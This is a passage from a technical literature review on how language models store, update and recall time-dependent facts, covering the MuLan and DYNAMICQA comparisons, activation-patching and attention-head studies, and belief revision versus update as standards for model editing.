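| Main measure | Exact match with the new object | Persuaded instances and size of the shift |

### Applying each method to the other's data

Dey and colleagues investigated the cause in March 2026. They first repeated both studies and found the original pattern each time. For MuLan, they used four of the six models and left out LLaMA and Alpaca, the two that did not fit the pattern. Their replication therefore confirms the result for the other four models but does not explain the exceptions.

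Next, they applied MuLan's method to *DYNAMICQA*. They turned its questions into sentences to complete, wrote five versions of each template, and left out the disputable facts. The table shows update success rates on both datasets.

| Model | MuLan: immutable, one object | MuLan: immutable, several objects | MuLan: mutable | DYNAMICQA: static | DYNAMICQA: temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.598 | 0.640 | 0.720 | 0.551 | 0.558 |
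| Llama-2-Chat | 0.387 | 0.400 | 0.524 | 0.443 | 0.266 |
| Falcon | 0.353 | 0.382 | 0.654 | 0.394 | 0.269 |
| Falcon-Instruct | 0.298 | 0.321 | 0.554 | 0.531 | 0.199 |

With the same method and models, whether mutable facts are easier to change depends on the dataset. Three of the four models updated *DYNAMICQA*'s temporal facts much less often than its static ones, and Llama-2 updated both at about the same rate. Dey and colleagues hesitate to conclude that temporal facts are harder to update. Only two of the four models were less accurate on temporal facts to begin with, and all four were slightly more confident about them, which could itself make a model less likely to adopt new information.

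MuLan has no passages, so to apply *DYNAMICQA*'s method to it, Dey and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write a Wikipedia-style passage for each fact. They used another model to discard passages that did not clearly support the fact, and inspected 200 of the results by hand. They then made altered versions in the same way as *DYNAMICQA*. They used 2,500 facts from each class and did not restrict them to memorised ones.

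| Model and measure | Immutable, one object | Immutable, several objects | Mutable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat: correct without a passage | 56.2% | 51.4% | 38.6% |
| Llama-2-Chat: gives the passage's answer | 97.8% | 81.5% | 93.8% |
| Llama-2-Chat: persuaded | 70.4% | 55.7% | 79.5% |
| Llama-2-Chat: coherent persuasion | 5.95 | 5.12 | 7.12 |
| Qwen2: correct without a passage | 54.3% | 42.9% | 33.4% |
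| Qwen2: gives the passage's answer | 89.9% | 75.2% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2: persuaded | 64.2% | 53.5% | 68.6% |
| Qwen2: coherent persuasion | 4.39 | 4.07 | 4.90 |

Mutable facts have the most persuaded instances and the highest persuasion scores, and Mistral's persuasion scores show the same pattern. Dey and colleagues conclude that MuLan's finding also holds on *DYNAMICQA*'s measures.

That conclusion needs a qualification, because the share of persuaded instances depends on how much the model knew beforehand. An unaltered passage cannot persuade a model that already gives the right answer. Llama-2-Chat knew about 56% of the single-object immutable answers, and half of the instances use unaltered passages, so at most about 72% of the instances could count as persuaded. It knew only 39% of the mutable answers, which raises the ceiling to about 81%. The observed shares were close to these ceilings,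 at 70% for immutable facts and 80% for mutable ones, so the gap is mostly due to the model knowing fewer of the mutable facts. Unaltered passages on known facts probably lower the coherent persuasion score too, since they give the model little reason to shift.

Mutable facts fall between the two immutable classes in how often the model gave the passage's answer. This is also true of Mistral, which gave that answer for 92.6% of single-object immutable facts, 88.4% of mutable facts and 78.7% of multi-object immutable facts. The advantage MuLan reports for mutable facts over single-object immutable ones therefore disappears when models read a passage and the measure ignores what they knew before.

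The same ceiling cannot explain *DYNAMICQA*'s original result. Llama-2-Chat answered fewer temporal questions than static ones correctly, so more temporal instances were open to persuasion, but fewer of them were persuaded.

### What DYNAMICQA's edit counts may be measuring

Dey and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to *DYNAMICQA*'s labels. Its static and temporal facts share 16 relations, and some of these, such as a film's director, cannot change. When Wikidata's entry for a director has several edits, editors were probably correcting it or clarifying which person it meant. The threshold for labelling a fact temporal is also low, and more than half of the temporal facts (1,369) have the minimum edit count of 2. Dey and colleagues give static facts a count of 1, while Marjanović and colleagues give them 0, so the two papers may differ on whether the original entry counts as an edit.

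Bad labels alone do not explain the result, however. If many temporal facts are really static, the difference between the two groups should shrink towards zero. But the gap in persuaded instances is at least 15 points, allowing for rounding, in every model that Dey and colleagues tested. Facts with many edits must differ from the rest in some other way that affects how models use a passage.

The number of correct answers is a plausible explanation. Edits are counted for each pair of subject and relation, so adding a second screenwriter to a film raises the count even though nothing about the film has changed. If the passage names both screenwriters and the altered version replaces only one, the model can reasonably answer with the other, but this does not count as being persuaded.

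Llama-2-Chat was persuaded in 56% of instances for MuLan's immutable facts with several objects, compared with 70% for single-object facts, and it was stubborn in 19%, compared with 3%. Change over time cannot explain this difference, since MuLan selected these facts as immutable. A model could instead keep its answer because more than one object is correct. If someone asks for a country that borders France, it may answer "Spain" before and after reading a passage about the border with Italy. *DYNAMICQA*'s temporal facts also have fewer persuaded and more stubborn instances. Nobody has tested whether multiple correct objects explain that result, but counting the recorded objects for each *DYNAMICQA* question would be a simple start.

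Using the same relations across the groups is still a good idea in principle, because it keeps the answer type and wording the same, which MuLan does not do. *DYNAMICQA*'s weakness is that it separates facts within a relation by edits, when it could have used dated changes.

Dey and colleagues also mention prompt wording, since *DYNAMICQA* has one template per relation and MuLan has five. Wording seems less important than the labels, because the gap remained in three of four models after they wrote five templates per relation for *DYNAMICQA*.

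### The Gemma 3 results

Both original studies used models with about seven billion parameters, and Marjanović and colleagues expected the effects to be weaker in larger models. Dey and colleagues repeated the two studies on three sizes of Gemma 3.

| Gemma 3 | MuLan update success: immutable, one object | Immutable, several objects | Mutable | DYNAMICQA persuaded: static | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
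| 1 billion parameters | 0.694 | 0.462 | 0.687 | 70.9% | 55.6% |
| 4 billion | 0.377 | 0.244 | 0.474 | 72.1% | 54.2% |
| 12 billion | 0.438 | 0.321 | 0.437 | 74.5% | 59.5% |

Dey and colleagues write that the MuLan columns show mutable facts are harder to update than single-object immutable ones in models with 1 and 12 billion parameters, and easier only at 4 billion. They infer that MuLan's claim that mutable facts are easier to update depends on model size.

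The differences for the smallest and largest models, 0.007 and 0.001, are too small to show that mutable facts are harder to update than immutable ones. Even with 2,138 facts per class, the largest sample in the original MuLan test, chance alone would often produce differences of 0.01 or more. The results are better described as two ties and one clear lead for mutable facts. The ties still count against the general claim that mutable facts are easier to update.

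Mutable facts score higher than immutable facts with several objects at every size of Gemma 3, by 0.225, 0.230 and 0.116. MuLan uses that immutable class to control for the number of answers, so the Gemma 3 results support Fierro and colleagues more than they contradict them. Of all the models given MuLan's own update test, only LLaMA and Alpaca show the opposite result, and Alpaca's difference is just 0.017.

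However, Gemma 3 differs from the other models on the control class, multi-object immutable facts. In the reproduction, Llama-2 and both Falcon models updated these facts slightly more often than single-object immutable facts, while all three Gemma 3 models updated them much less often. The Gemma 3 models may have updated mutable facts more often than the control class because relations in that class, such as twinned towns or diplomatic relations, are especially hard for them. Many of MuLan's mutable relations also have only one correct object at a time, unlike the relations in the control class.

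*DYNAMICQA*'s gap in persuaded instances, by contrast, is about 15 points in both the smallest and the largest model and 18 in the middle one, so it does not steadily decline with size. One would expect this pattern if the gap comes from the questions and passages. Twelve billion parameters is small by current standards, so a much larger model might behave differently.

### What a decisive experiment would control

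The best comparison would hold the relation fixed and vary only whether the fact can still change. For example, it could compare the employers of living physicists, which can change, with those of dead physicists, which can't. Both sets of questions can use the same template and have the same type of answer, as long as the tense doesn't reveal who is alive. If models answer with a new employer given in the prompt more often for living physicists, the possibility of change is a likely reason. If they do so equally often for both groups, MuLan's result probably comes from other differences between its relations.

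The experimenters would need to match the pairs on how well known the subjects are, how many employers each has had, and the probabilities the model assigns to the old and new answers. They would also need to use facts that the model answers correctly, but not only those with the highest probabilities, because that would exclude the competing answers that are central to *DYNAMICQA*'s explanation.

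An experiment should present new information about each fact in three forms: a supposition, a plain statement and a passage reporting a dated event. Neither study tested dated reports, although a retrieval system would usually supply one after a real change. MuLan's replacements were random and *DYNAMICQA*'s were only similar to the original, so some may have been implausible. Experimenters could avoid this by using real changes that happened after the model's knowledge cutoff, and inventing similarly plausible changes for people who have died.

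The choice of measure should keep three quantities apart: where the model starts, how far the new text moves it, and which answer it finally gives. The loss in *DYNAMICQA* concerns the start, coherent persuasion concerns the movement, and update success concerns the final answer. A measure of movement with a direction would be

$$\Delta = \log\frac{P(\text{new} \mid q, c)}{P(\text{old} \mid q, c)} - \log\frac{P(\text{new} \mid q)}{P(\text{old} \mid q)}$$

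where $q$ is the question and $c$ is the text that supplies the new answer. If the old answer is initially 100 times as probable as the new one, and the text makes the new one 10 times as probable as the old, the odds have moved by a factor of 1,000. The same movement would not be enough if the old answer had started out 10,000 times as probable. A temporal fact could therefore move further than a static one and still keep its old answer, in which case both sides could be partly right.

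Finally, the experiment would need to cover many relations, with separate results for each. Fierro and colleagues drew their mutable facts from at most 13 relations, so one or two easy ones could raise the average for the whole class. If a difference appeared in most relations, and in models from several families, it would be much harder to attribute to the choice of questions.

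## How a model holds an old and a new answer together

*DYNAMICQA*'s explanation of its result assumes that a model's weights can hold several answers to one question. If they can, an outdated answer has two possible causes. The model may never have learned the new fact and would need to be given it. Or it may have learned both answers and ranked the old one higher, so rewording the question might produce the new one. A test that checks only whether the answer is current can't distinguish these causes.

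### Conflict between stored answers

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, use the term parametric temporal conflict for a model that can give the new answer but ranks the old one higher by default. If $q$ is a question without a date and $c$ is a date cue, their definition has two conditions:

$$P(\text{old} \mid q) > P(\text{new} \mid q) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(\text{new} \mid q, c) \gg P(\text{old} \mid q, c)$$

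They tested it on 8,746 handovers between successive office-holders from Wikidata. The records cover five relations: head of state, head of government, chief executive, chairperson and head coach. Each handover happened between 2010 and 2024, the outgoing person had served at least 180 days, and the successor's term began within 60 days of the predecessor's ending. The researchers applied these conditions automatically but had not finished a planned manual check of 200 records.

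Every record has an undated prompt, such as "Who is the head of state of France?", and a dated one that begins with "As of" and a time in the new person's term. For each prompt, Hossain and colleagues compared the average log-probability per token of the two names. The four models were base models, trained to continue text but not trained further as chat assistants.

A model that has never seen the new name could still favour it by chance when the prompt changes, so the researchers kept a record only if the new name scored at least −3 on the dated prompt, or about 5% per token. This filter is lenient, because a three-token name at the threshold has a total probability of about 1 in 8,000, and many other answers could rank above it.

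| | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old name ranked higher without a date | 53.0% | 54.4% | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| Of all records: old higher without a date, new higher with one | 2.4% | 3.6% | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Records that pass the filter | 28.2% | 39.8% | 64.6% | 66.1% |
| Conflict rate among those records | 4.1% | 7.1% | 8.5% | 10.3% |

Conflict by this definition does occur, but it explains few of the outdated preferences. The cases that pass the filter make up 2% (the smallest Qwen) to 13% (Llama) of the records in which a model ranked the old name higher. In about half of all records, the model still ranked the old name higher when the question gave a date in the new person's term.

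Some of the conflicts may also be accidental. The published rates imply that adding the date moved 2.4% to 7.3% of records from the old name to the new one, but also moved 1.6% to 2.8% from the new name to the old one. In the smallest model the two figures are 2.4% and 1.9%, close to what we would expect if the date merely disturbed two similar scores. The imbalance is much clearer in Mistral and Llama.

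In some of the benchmark's handovers, the successor has since been replaced too. One record covers France's change from Nicolas Sarkozy to François Hollande in 2012, but Emmanuel Macron succeeded Hollande in 2017. If a recent model ranks Sarkozy above Hollande when the question gives no date, it is ranking one former president above another. Such a case still shows that a date can change which name ranks higher, but not that an outdated answer ranks above the current one.

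### What a date cue can recover

Hossain and colleagues counted a case as a conflict only if a date cue recovered the new answer, so a more informative test is whether a differently worded cue also works. When they put "In", the date and a colon before the undated question, the new name ranked higher in 61% of conflict cases for the smallest Qwen and 78% to 81% for the other models. In the remaining 19% to 39%, recovering the new answer depended on the cue's original wording.

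Asking for the current fact without giving a date worked in only 15% to 42% of cases, so the specific date seems to matter more than a general request for recent information. But the experimenters chose each date from the new person's term, which requires knowing when the change happened. A user who doesn't know that could give today's date, though the study did not test this.

Ranking one name above another is also much easier for a model than producing that name. When the models wrote freely on conflict cases set aside for testing, they gave the new name only 1% to 15% of the time with the date prefix and 0% to 21% without it. Base models often continued such questions with a definition, for example that Sri Lanka's head of state is the President. Chat models might do better, but the study excluded them because their extra training could obscure what the original weights contain.

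*Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues, 2025) gives more evidence that dates have a real but unreliable effect. The test kept the answer fixed and varied the date, for example by comparing the probability of "Barack Obama" as the US president in 2011 and in 1998. It covered 18 models and 2,003 past facts from 86 relations. Among the best five models, a correct date gave the answer a higher probability than an incorrect one in 72% to 83% of comparisons.

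Averaged over all models, the probability was highest for dates within the fact's period and fell gradually with distance from it. A model that looked up dates in a table would show a sharp drop at each end. Even in the most consistent model, Gemma 2 27B, only 6% of facts passed every comparison, or about 10% when the dates were whole years. This test is strict, because each fact has hundreds of comparisons and fails if the model gets any of them wrong, but the result still shows that a correct answer for one year is weak evidence that the model will be right about the next.

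When a question has no date, the model also has to supply one. Van Adrichem and colleagues inferred the year a model treats as current from its choice of verb tense. They also tried to infer it from the model's factual knowledge, but neither of their two factual tests gave a clear year. Models may therefore answer undated questions without settling on any one date. If so, the answer with the most support in the training text would have an advantage, even if it is old.

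### Which facts conflict

Before filtering, conflict was most common for heads of state in every model, at rates from 6.6% to 23.5%, two to three times those of the next-highest relation. Hossain and colleagues had only 183 such records, but the result is plausible. Old and new presidents both usually receive plenty of coverage, while a model may have learned neither of the last two mayors of a small town. A high conflict rate can therefore be a sign that a model has learned more facts, which would also explain why the rate is lowest in the smallest model.

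The conflict rate also varied with the date of the change. In the three larger models, it peaked for handovers in 2020 and 2021, and only Llama, which has a later training cutoff, still had a substantial rate for 2022 to 2024. This fits the averaging that Dhingra and colleagues describe, since training text mentions a recent successor less often than the predecessor, but nobody counted the mentions in these models' training data.

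The models rarely conflicted on the same records. At least one model had a conflict in 1,287 records, but all four did in only six. Mistral and Llama shared 193 conflicting records, and the two Qwen models shared 38. Hossain and colleagues interpret this difference as a sign that recent training data matters more than model family, but Mistral and Llama also had more conflicts overall. At the published rates, chance would produce about 38 shared records for Mistral and Llama and about 8 for the Qwen models. Both pairs therefore overlap about five times as much as expected by chance, so the comparison does not favour either explanation.

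To detect conflicts without knowing the two answers in advance, Hossain and colleagues trained a linear probe on each model's activations for the undated question and tested it on subjects it had not seen. Its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. At their main threshold, it found only 3% to 23% of the conflicts.

Elbadry and colleagues' probe did far better, but they used it to detect answers that had gone out of date after the training cutoff, so the model could not have learned the replacements. A developer may therefore be able to tell that an answer is probably outdated, but not whether the weights already contain the new one.

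### Copying a state from a dated question

Activation patching tests what an internal state does by copying it from one run of a model into another. Meng and colleagues used a version called causal tracing, which copies states from a clean run into a noisy one, to look for where a model stores the location of the Space Needle. Hossain and colleagues copied states from a question that included a date into one that didn't.

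1. They ran the dated question and saved the vector at its last token in every layer.
2. They ran the undated question, but in one layer they replaced the vector at the last token with the saved one.
3. They let the remaining layers finish and checked whether the new name now ranked above the old one.

Patching the most effective layer changed the ranking in 72% of conflict cases for the smallest Qwen and 82% to 85% for the other three models. Counting from zero, this was layer 23 in both Qwen models, which have 28 layers, and layer 30 in Mistral and layer 31 in Llama, which have 32 each. Llama's was therefore its last layer. Six neighbouring layers in each Qwen model, nine in Llama and 14 in Mistral worked almost as well. Patching had almost no effect in roughly the first 60% of each network.

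The high success rates in the last layers are not very surprising, because the vector at the last token there largely determines the next word, so copying it is close to copying the answer. In Llama's final layer, the patched run must begin its answer exactly as the dated run would. The failure of patching in earlier layers is more informative, because it suggests that the last token does not yet carry a choice between the two names at that depth.

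Hossain and colleagues also calculated the average change that a date cue causes in the activations and added it to the undated run. This made the new name rank above the old one in 29% to 62% of conflict cases, compared with 18% to 31% for a random change of the same size. The gap was large in the Qwen models but only five to seven percentage points in Mistral and Llama. Since even a random change reversed up to 31% of rankings, the old name must often have been only slightly ahead.

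### Attention heads that respond to dates

Patching a whole layer doesn't show which components use the date. In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) looked for these components among attention heads, which work in parallel within each attention module. They estimated how much each connection in a model contributed to a correct answer and removed those that contributed little. The remaining connections form a circuit, a small part of the network that roughly reproduces the answer.

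Park and colleagues built circuits for dated facts, such as David Beckham's team or South Korea's president in 1999, 2004 and 2009. For comparison, they built circuits for facts with no date, such as the number of sides of a triangle. Most of the MLPs appeared in both kinds of circuit. A few attention heads, which they call temporal heads, appeared in nearly every circuit for dated facts but in none of the others. These heads attend strongly to the year and to the subject that follows it.

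Setting the heads' output to zero tests what they do. For the structured facts, the score is the probability of the correct answer divided by the total probability of all the candidates, such as all the presidents a country had in the period. TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, is scored by F1.

| Model | Heads removed | Dated facts | Time-invariant facts | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
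| Llama-2-Chat 7B | layer 15, head 0; layer 18, head 3 | 29.7 → 25.6 | 61.8 → 61.7 | 55.4 → 54.9 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | layer 17, head 15 | 22.4 → 19.8 | 62.7 → 62.6 | 49.7 → 49.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | layer 10, head 13 | 35.4 → 26.0 | 59.8 → 60.6 | 46.8 → 46.2 |

The contrast between dated and time-invariant facts appears in all three models' averages, but the results differ greatly by topic. Phi-3-mini's drop comes almost entirely from defence budgets, where its score fell from 73.7 to 11.5. Without that topic, its average falls by less than one point. About half of Llama-2-Chat's drop comes from questions about the most popular film of a given year.

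The results for presidents are more typical. Without the heads, the score fell from 80.7 to 75.6 in Llama-2-Chat, from 57.2 to 49.4 in Qwen and from 72.1 to 69.6 in Phi-3-mini. For athletes' teams, it hardly changed in any model. The heads therefore contribute to dated recall, but most of it remains without them. Park and colleagues found further heads that appear in some of the dated circuits, and these may also contribute.

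The heads also appeared, more weakly, when the prompt replaced "In 2004" with a reference to the year of the Athens Olympics, so they do not respond only to digits. They did not appear for Roman numerals or for the number of sides of a shape. In another experiment, Park and colleagues took the output of single heads from prompts the model answered correctly and added it to prompts where the model had chosen the wrong year's answer. In Llama-2-Chat, head 3 in layer 18 succeeded most often. In one example, it changed the model's answer for the Russian president in 2009 from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev.

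### Tracing the date and the subject separately

*PRISM Edit* uses causal tracing to find when a model combines the date with the subject. It adds noise to either the subject's name or the date, rather than only to the name, and then restores the output of one MLP or attention module at a time. A module's indirect effect is how much probability the correct answer regains when its output is restored. The main analysis averages this effect over 500 dated facts that Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers correctly.

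When the noise was in the name, restoring MLPs in layers 4 to 8 at the name's last token gave the strongest recovery, with a peak of 0.549 in layer 4. When the noise was in the date, restoring the same MLPs had almost no effect. The vector at the name's last token was also nearly the same for two different dates, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.97 in these layers. *PRISM Edit* concludes that the early MLPs retrieve information about the subject almost regardless of the date.

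Attention carries the date to the last token of the prompt from about layer 5, most strongly in layers 10 to 15, with an indirect effect of 0.356 in layer 10. Information about the subject arrives later, around layer 16. The last-token vectors for the two dates then become more alike, with a cosine of about 0.82, presumably because both now contain the same subject. In the upper layers the cosine falls to about 0.70 as the model forms a different answer for each date. In GPT-J, too, the date's route was active in earlier layers than the subject's.

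*PRISM Edit* then took a Llama-3 model already edited to give one answer for the past and another for the present, and blocked the last token's attention to the date in selected layers. Blocking it in layers 2 to 8 reduced the share of records with both answers right from 74% to 23%, while the score for undated questions stayed at 76%. Blocking it in layers 9 to 15, where tracing had found the strongest transport, made almost no difference. The later transport may repeat information that has already arrived. The test covered only 100 records, and an unedited model might depend on the route differently.

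The similarity figure is also too weak to support the claim that subject retrieval ignores the date. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.97 still differ by about a quarter of their length, which leaves room for information about the year even if most of the vector describes the subject. The noise test is better evidence because it measures an effect on the answer.

### Where the methods agree

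All the Llama models in these experiments have 32 layers, which makes the depths easy to compare.

| Study | What the experiment changes | Where the date matters |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Removes single attention heads | Heads in layers 15 and 18 |
| *PRISM Edit* | Adds noise to the date, then restores components | Attention in layers 10 to 15; answers separate in the upper layers |
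| Hossain and colleagues | Copies the last token's state from a dated question | Strongest in layers 23 to 31 |

The results fit a common account in which a model first retrieves information about the subject, attention brings in the date, and the later layers make one of the possible answers more likely. Their agreement gives this account some support because the methods have different weaknesses. Removing an attention head can disturb other processes, noise can create inputs unlike ordinary text, and patching late layers can just copy an answer.

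*PRISM Edit* and Hossain and colleagues disagree about what the last token's state contains halfway through the network. According to *PRISM Edit*, the date has reached it by layer 15. If so, copying the state from that layer into an undated question should carry the date over, and the later layers should select the new name. Yet Hossain and colleagues found almost no effect before about layer 18. The difference might come from the facts, since *PRISM Edit* used ones that the model answers correctly and Hossain and colleagues used conflict cases. It might also come from comparing a noisy date with no date. Running both interventions on the same prompts would resolve the disagreement.

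The papers disagree more sharply about the subject's own vector. Park and colleagues argue that a model merges the year into the subject, so that "Lionel Messi in 1999" is almost a separate entity. Their causal tracing restored the subject and year together, which makes their effects hard to separate. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) describes the evidence as a single illustrative example. *PRISM Edit* has stronger evidence on this point because it added noise to the name and the date separately and averaged over 500 facts.

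### Conflicts without dates

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, studied competing facts that have no dates to separate them. They wrote biographies of 2,000 fictional people. Half had two biographies that differed in one detail, such as the university they attended. The researchers trained four models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on all the biographies, and a second copy of each model on a version without the contradictions.

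They then read off each layer's provisional prediction by treating its vector as if it came from the last layer. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, both copies became steadily more certain up to layer 40. After that, the copy with contradictory training became less certain, while the other continued to settle on its answer. The other three models showed the same pattern near the end. The patching experiments of Hossain and colleagues also found that the choice happens late.

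Pham and colleagues also looked for attention heads that settle conflicts in general. They took the heads that ranked among the most influential in at least half of the cases and replaced their output with that of the copy without contradictions. This switched the answer in 5% to 52% of the fictional cases, but in only 3% to 29% of the conflicts they created from *DYNAMICQA*'s real subjects. Choosing 30 heads separately for each case and amplifying them succeeded in 84% to 99% of cases for fictional people and 48% to 78% for real subjects.

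They infer that each competing fact has its own pathway and that the more strongly activated one determines the answer. This is compatible with temporal heads, because a prompt without a date contains nothing for those heads to use. If more training text has strengthened the old answer's pathway, this may also explain why an undated question so often produces that answer. But the experiment did not vary how often each version appeared, so it does not test that idea.

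### Date cues and immutable facts

None of these experiments shows whether models process time differently for mutable and immutable relations. Hossain and colleagues tested only offices whose holders change, and *PRISM Edit* traced only facts from TIMECONFLICT. Park and colleagues included time-invariant facts, but these concerned the colour of fruit, the sides of shapes, Roman numerals and the categories of objects, not people or organisations. The prompts for these facts also contained no year, which may be why the temporal heads were absent from those circuits.

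The closest evidence on adding dates to stable facts is behavioural. *Carpe Diem* (2023), an evaluation of models whose training continues as the world changes, put "As of May 2023" in front of questions about new, edited and unchanged facts. Accuracy fell considerably, partly because models tended to repeat the date from the prompt when a question asked for a date. Adding a date can therefore lower accuracy on questions that do not need one, but the result does not show what inside the model causes the drop. The unchanged facts may also still be mutable, since they were only stable over one period.

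A direct test would trace two dated questions about the same person, one about their place of birth and one about their employer. If the temporal heads attend to the year in both, the model has a general mechanism for reading dates, and the birthplace question has no second answer to select. If they attend to the year only in the employer question, the relation affects whether the model uses the date.

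## Correcting an error and recording a change

A correction replaces an answer that was never true, whereas after a change the old answer is still true of earlier dates. Edits are usually written as (subject, relation, old object → new object), which does not distinguish between the two.

### Revising beliefs and updating them

Logicians separated these two cases long before language models existed. In *On the Difference between Updating a Knowledge Base and Revising It*, Katsuno and Mendelzon (1991) distinguished revision, which takes in new information about a world that has stayed the same, from update, which brings a knowledge base into line with a world that has changed. One of their examples of an update, from the 1992 version of the paper in a collection edited by Gärdenfors, is "increase Joe's salary by 5%". The standard theory of belief change at the time was AGM, named after Alchourrón,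 Gärdenfors and Makinson. Katsuno and Mendelzon argued that its rules suit revision but need drastic changes to describe update.

In their best-known example, which Aravanis (2021) works through in detail in *Relevance in Belief Update*, an observer looks into a dim room. Either a book or a magazine is on the table, but not both, and the observer can't tell which. The new sentence is "The book is not on the table."

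Suppose the observer learns this from a better look at the same scene. Nothing has moved, so the magazine must be on the table. Suppose instead that the observer had told a robot to put the book on the floor if it was on the table. The book may have been there, in which case the table is now empty, or the magazine may have been there all along.

| Possible state before | After revision | After update |
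|---|---|---|
| Book on the table, magazine on the floor | Drops out | Both on the floor |
| Magazine on the table, book on the floor | Remains | Remains |
| What the observer now believes about the magazine | It is on the table | It may be on the table or the floor |

In symbols, let $[K]$ be the set of states that are possible given beliefs $K$, and $[\varphi]$ the set of states in which the new sentence $\varphi$ is true. Revision ($*$) and update ($\diamond$) give

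$$[K * \varphi] = \min\big([\varphi], \preceq_K\big), \qquad [K \diamond \varphi] = \bigcup_{w \in [K]} \min\big([\varphi], \preceq_w\big)$$

Revision ranks all states once, by how plausible they are given $K$, and keeps the most plausible ones in which $\varphi$ is true. Update replaces each previously possible state $w$ with the states nearest to $w$ in which $\varphi$ is true. In the table, the nearest state is assumed to be the one with the fewest differences from $w$. Aravanis proves that Katsuno and Mendelzon's rules do not guarantee this, and that some operations satisfying them still move the magazine onto the table. He adds the condition that an update must not change irrelevant parts of a state.

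The two results differ because an AGM rule requires revision to keep all existing beliefs when the new sentence is compatible with them. "Exactly one of them is on the table" is compatible with the book being on the floor, so revision keeps it. Update is guaranteed to keep every old belief only if the new sentence was already one of them.

In *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision*, Bonanno (2024) compares the rules one by one and finds that revision is formally a stronger version of a strict form of update. He argues that this casts doubt on the usual view that the two are different responses to new information. The difference still matters in practice for editing, because a new sentence alone doesn't show whether it corrects an error or records a change, so the person who supplies it must also say which.

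Neither operation, as defined so far, records whether the old belief was ever right. In *Iterated Belief Change in the Situation Calculus*, Shapiro, Pagnucco and colleagues describe an agent that also has beliefs about its own past. In their example, the agent is in one room and believes that the light in the other room is off. It walks into the other room, changes its belief about its location, and then senses that the light is on. It now believes that it was right about its earlier location but wrong about the light. An edited model needs to make the same distinction to answer questions about the past.

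### Birthplace, spouse and nationality

Let $A(s, r, t)$ be the set of answers that a model gives for subject $s$ and relation $r$ at time $t$, and let $N$ be the new set. A change that took effect at time $d$ should produce

$$A'(s,r,t) = \begin{cases} A(s,r,t) & \text{if } t < d \\ N & \text{if } t \ge d \end{cases}$$

A correction should produce $A'(s,r,t) = N$ for every time that the error covered.

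A person's place of birth is immutable, so a new answer is always a correction. If a biographer discovers that the novelist was born in Geneva and not in Lyon, the edit should also remove facts that depended on the old answer, such as that she was born in France or belongs on a list of authors born in Lyon. It should keep facts that have their own evidence, such as her childhood in Lyon if the model also learned of it from school records.

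When a person's spouse changes, most consequences of the old answer remain true of the past. Suppose the novelist divorced Paul in 2023 and married Claire in 2025. Paul's sister was still her sister-in-law in 2015, and only present-tense facts, such as who her mother-in-law is, need new answers. The edit also has to record both the divorce and the new marriage. If it gave only Claire's name and the date of the second wedding, the model would still name Paul as the novelist's spouse in 2024, when she was unmarried.

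Nationality is the hardest of the three, since the sentence "The novelist is Canadian" could report at least four situations.

| What the new sentence reports | Nationality in 2015 | Nationality now |
|---|---|---|
| She became Canadian in 2024 and gave up French citizenship | French | Canadian |
| She became Canadian in 2024 and kept French citizenship | French | French and Canadian |
| She was always only Canadian, and "French" was a mistake | Canadian | Canadian |
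| She always had both, and the record was incomplete | French and Canadian | French and Canadian |

The first and third situations have the same answer today, so a test without dates can't show whether a naturalisation was edited as if it were a mistake. The third situation, a mistake, calls for a replacement edit, which makes the new object the answer for every date. The first, a naturalisation, calls for a dated edit, which makes the new object the current answer and keeps the old one for earlier dates.

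### Belief revision as a standard for model editing

Research on model editing often takes its goal from belief revision, where a model should stay logically consistent after it takes in a new fact. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber et al., 2024) lists 12 open problems with this goal. The paper's own standard is a Bayesian agent, which gives each belief a probability and adjusts that probability in proportion to the evidence.

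One objection from Hase and colleagues is that edits lack context. A request such as "The Space Needle is in London" comes without a source, supporting evidence or a conversation that would help to interpret it. They are mainly concerned with ambiguous claims and untrustworthy users, and don't discuss another piece of missing context, whether the world has changed.

They also point out that a new fact can leave many possibilities open. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, nobody could infer the new address from that alone. The same problem arises when a historian shows that a painter was not born in the town on record but cannot name the right one. In both cases the model should stop giving the old answer, but there is no definite answer to replace it.

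Another objection is that most tests measure how well a method turns true answers into false ones. Hase and colleagues cite earlier work showing that inserting falsehoods is easier than correcting a model's mistakes, so these tests may overstate how well a method fixes errors. They suggest testing with facts that emerged after a model's knowledge cutoff, but doubt that these resemble older facts that the model has misunderstood. Success at recording changes may therefore not carry over to correcting errors.

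The most basic doubt Hase and colleagues raise is whether language models have beliefs that an edit can revise. Pretraining uses a fixed collection of text and never requires a model to revise a belief in light of news, so it is unclear why a few training steps towards "Cowboy Carter" as Beyoncé's latest album should make the model rationally revise its other beliefs about her. A model may also imitate many different authors, in which case an edit might change the views of only some of them. However, Hase and colleagues also mention evidence that models sometimes learn more from reliable sources during fine-tuning, which would be a first step towards rational revision.

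To measure how far an edited model falls short, the researchers trained a small model with 83 million parameters on generated sentences about Wikidata subjects. They built dependencies into the data, so that place of birth made certain citizenships likely and place of education made certain occupations likely. They made 5,000 test edits by fine-tuning a small set of added weights, and compared the model's answers with those of a Bayesian agent that had seen the same sentences.

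The edited model almost always gave the new object when asked for it directly. But when the edit should have changed the most likely answer to a dependent question, the model agreed with the Bayesian agent only 1% of the time, down from 97% before the edit. Answers about other subjects hardly changed. Hase and colleagues note that a larger model might do better.

The standard is also stricter than it would be in real life. In the generated world, a person's occupation depends only on education, so changing someone's university can change their occupation from film producer to politician. If a model was trained on many real articles about someone's films, there is good reason for it to keep "producer" even after an edit to the person's degree.

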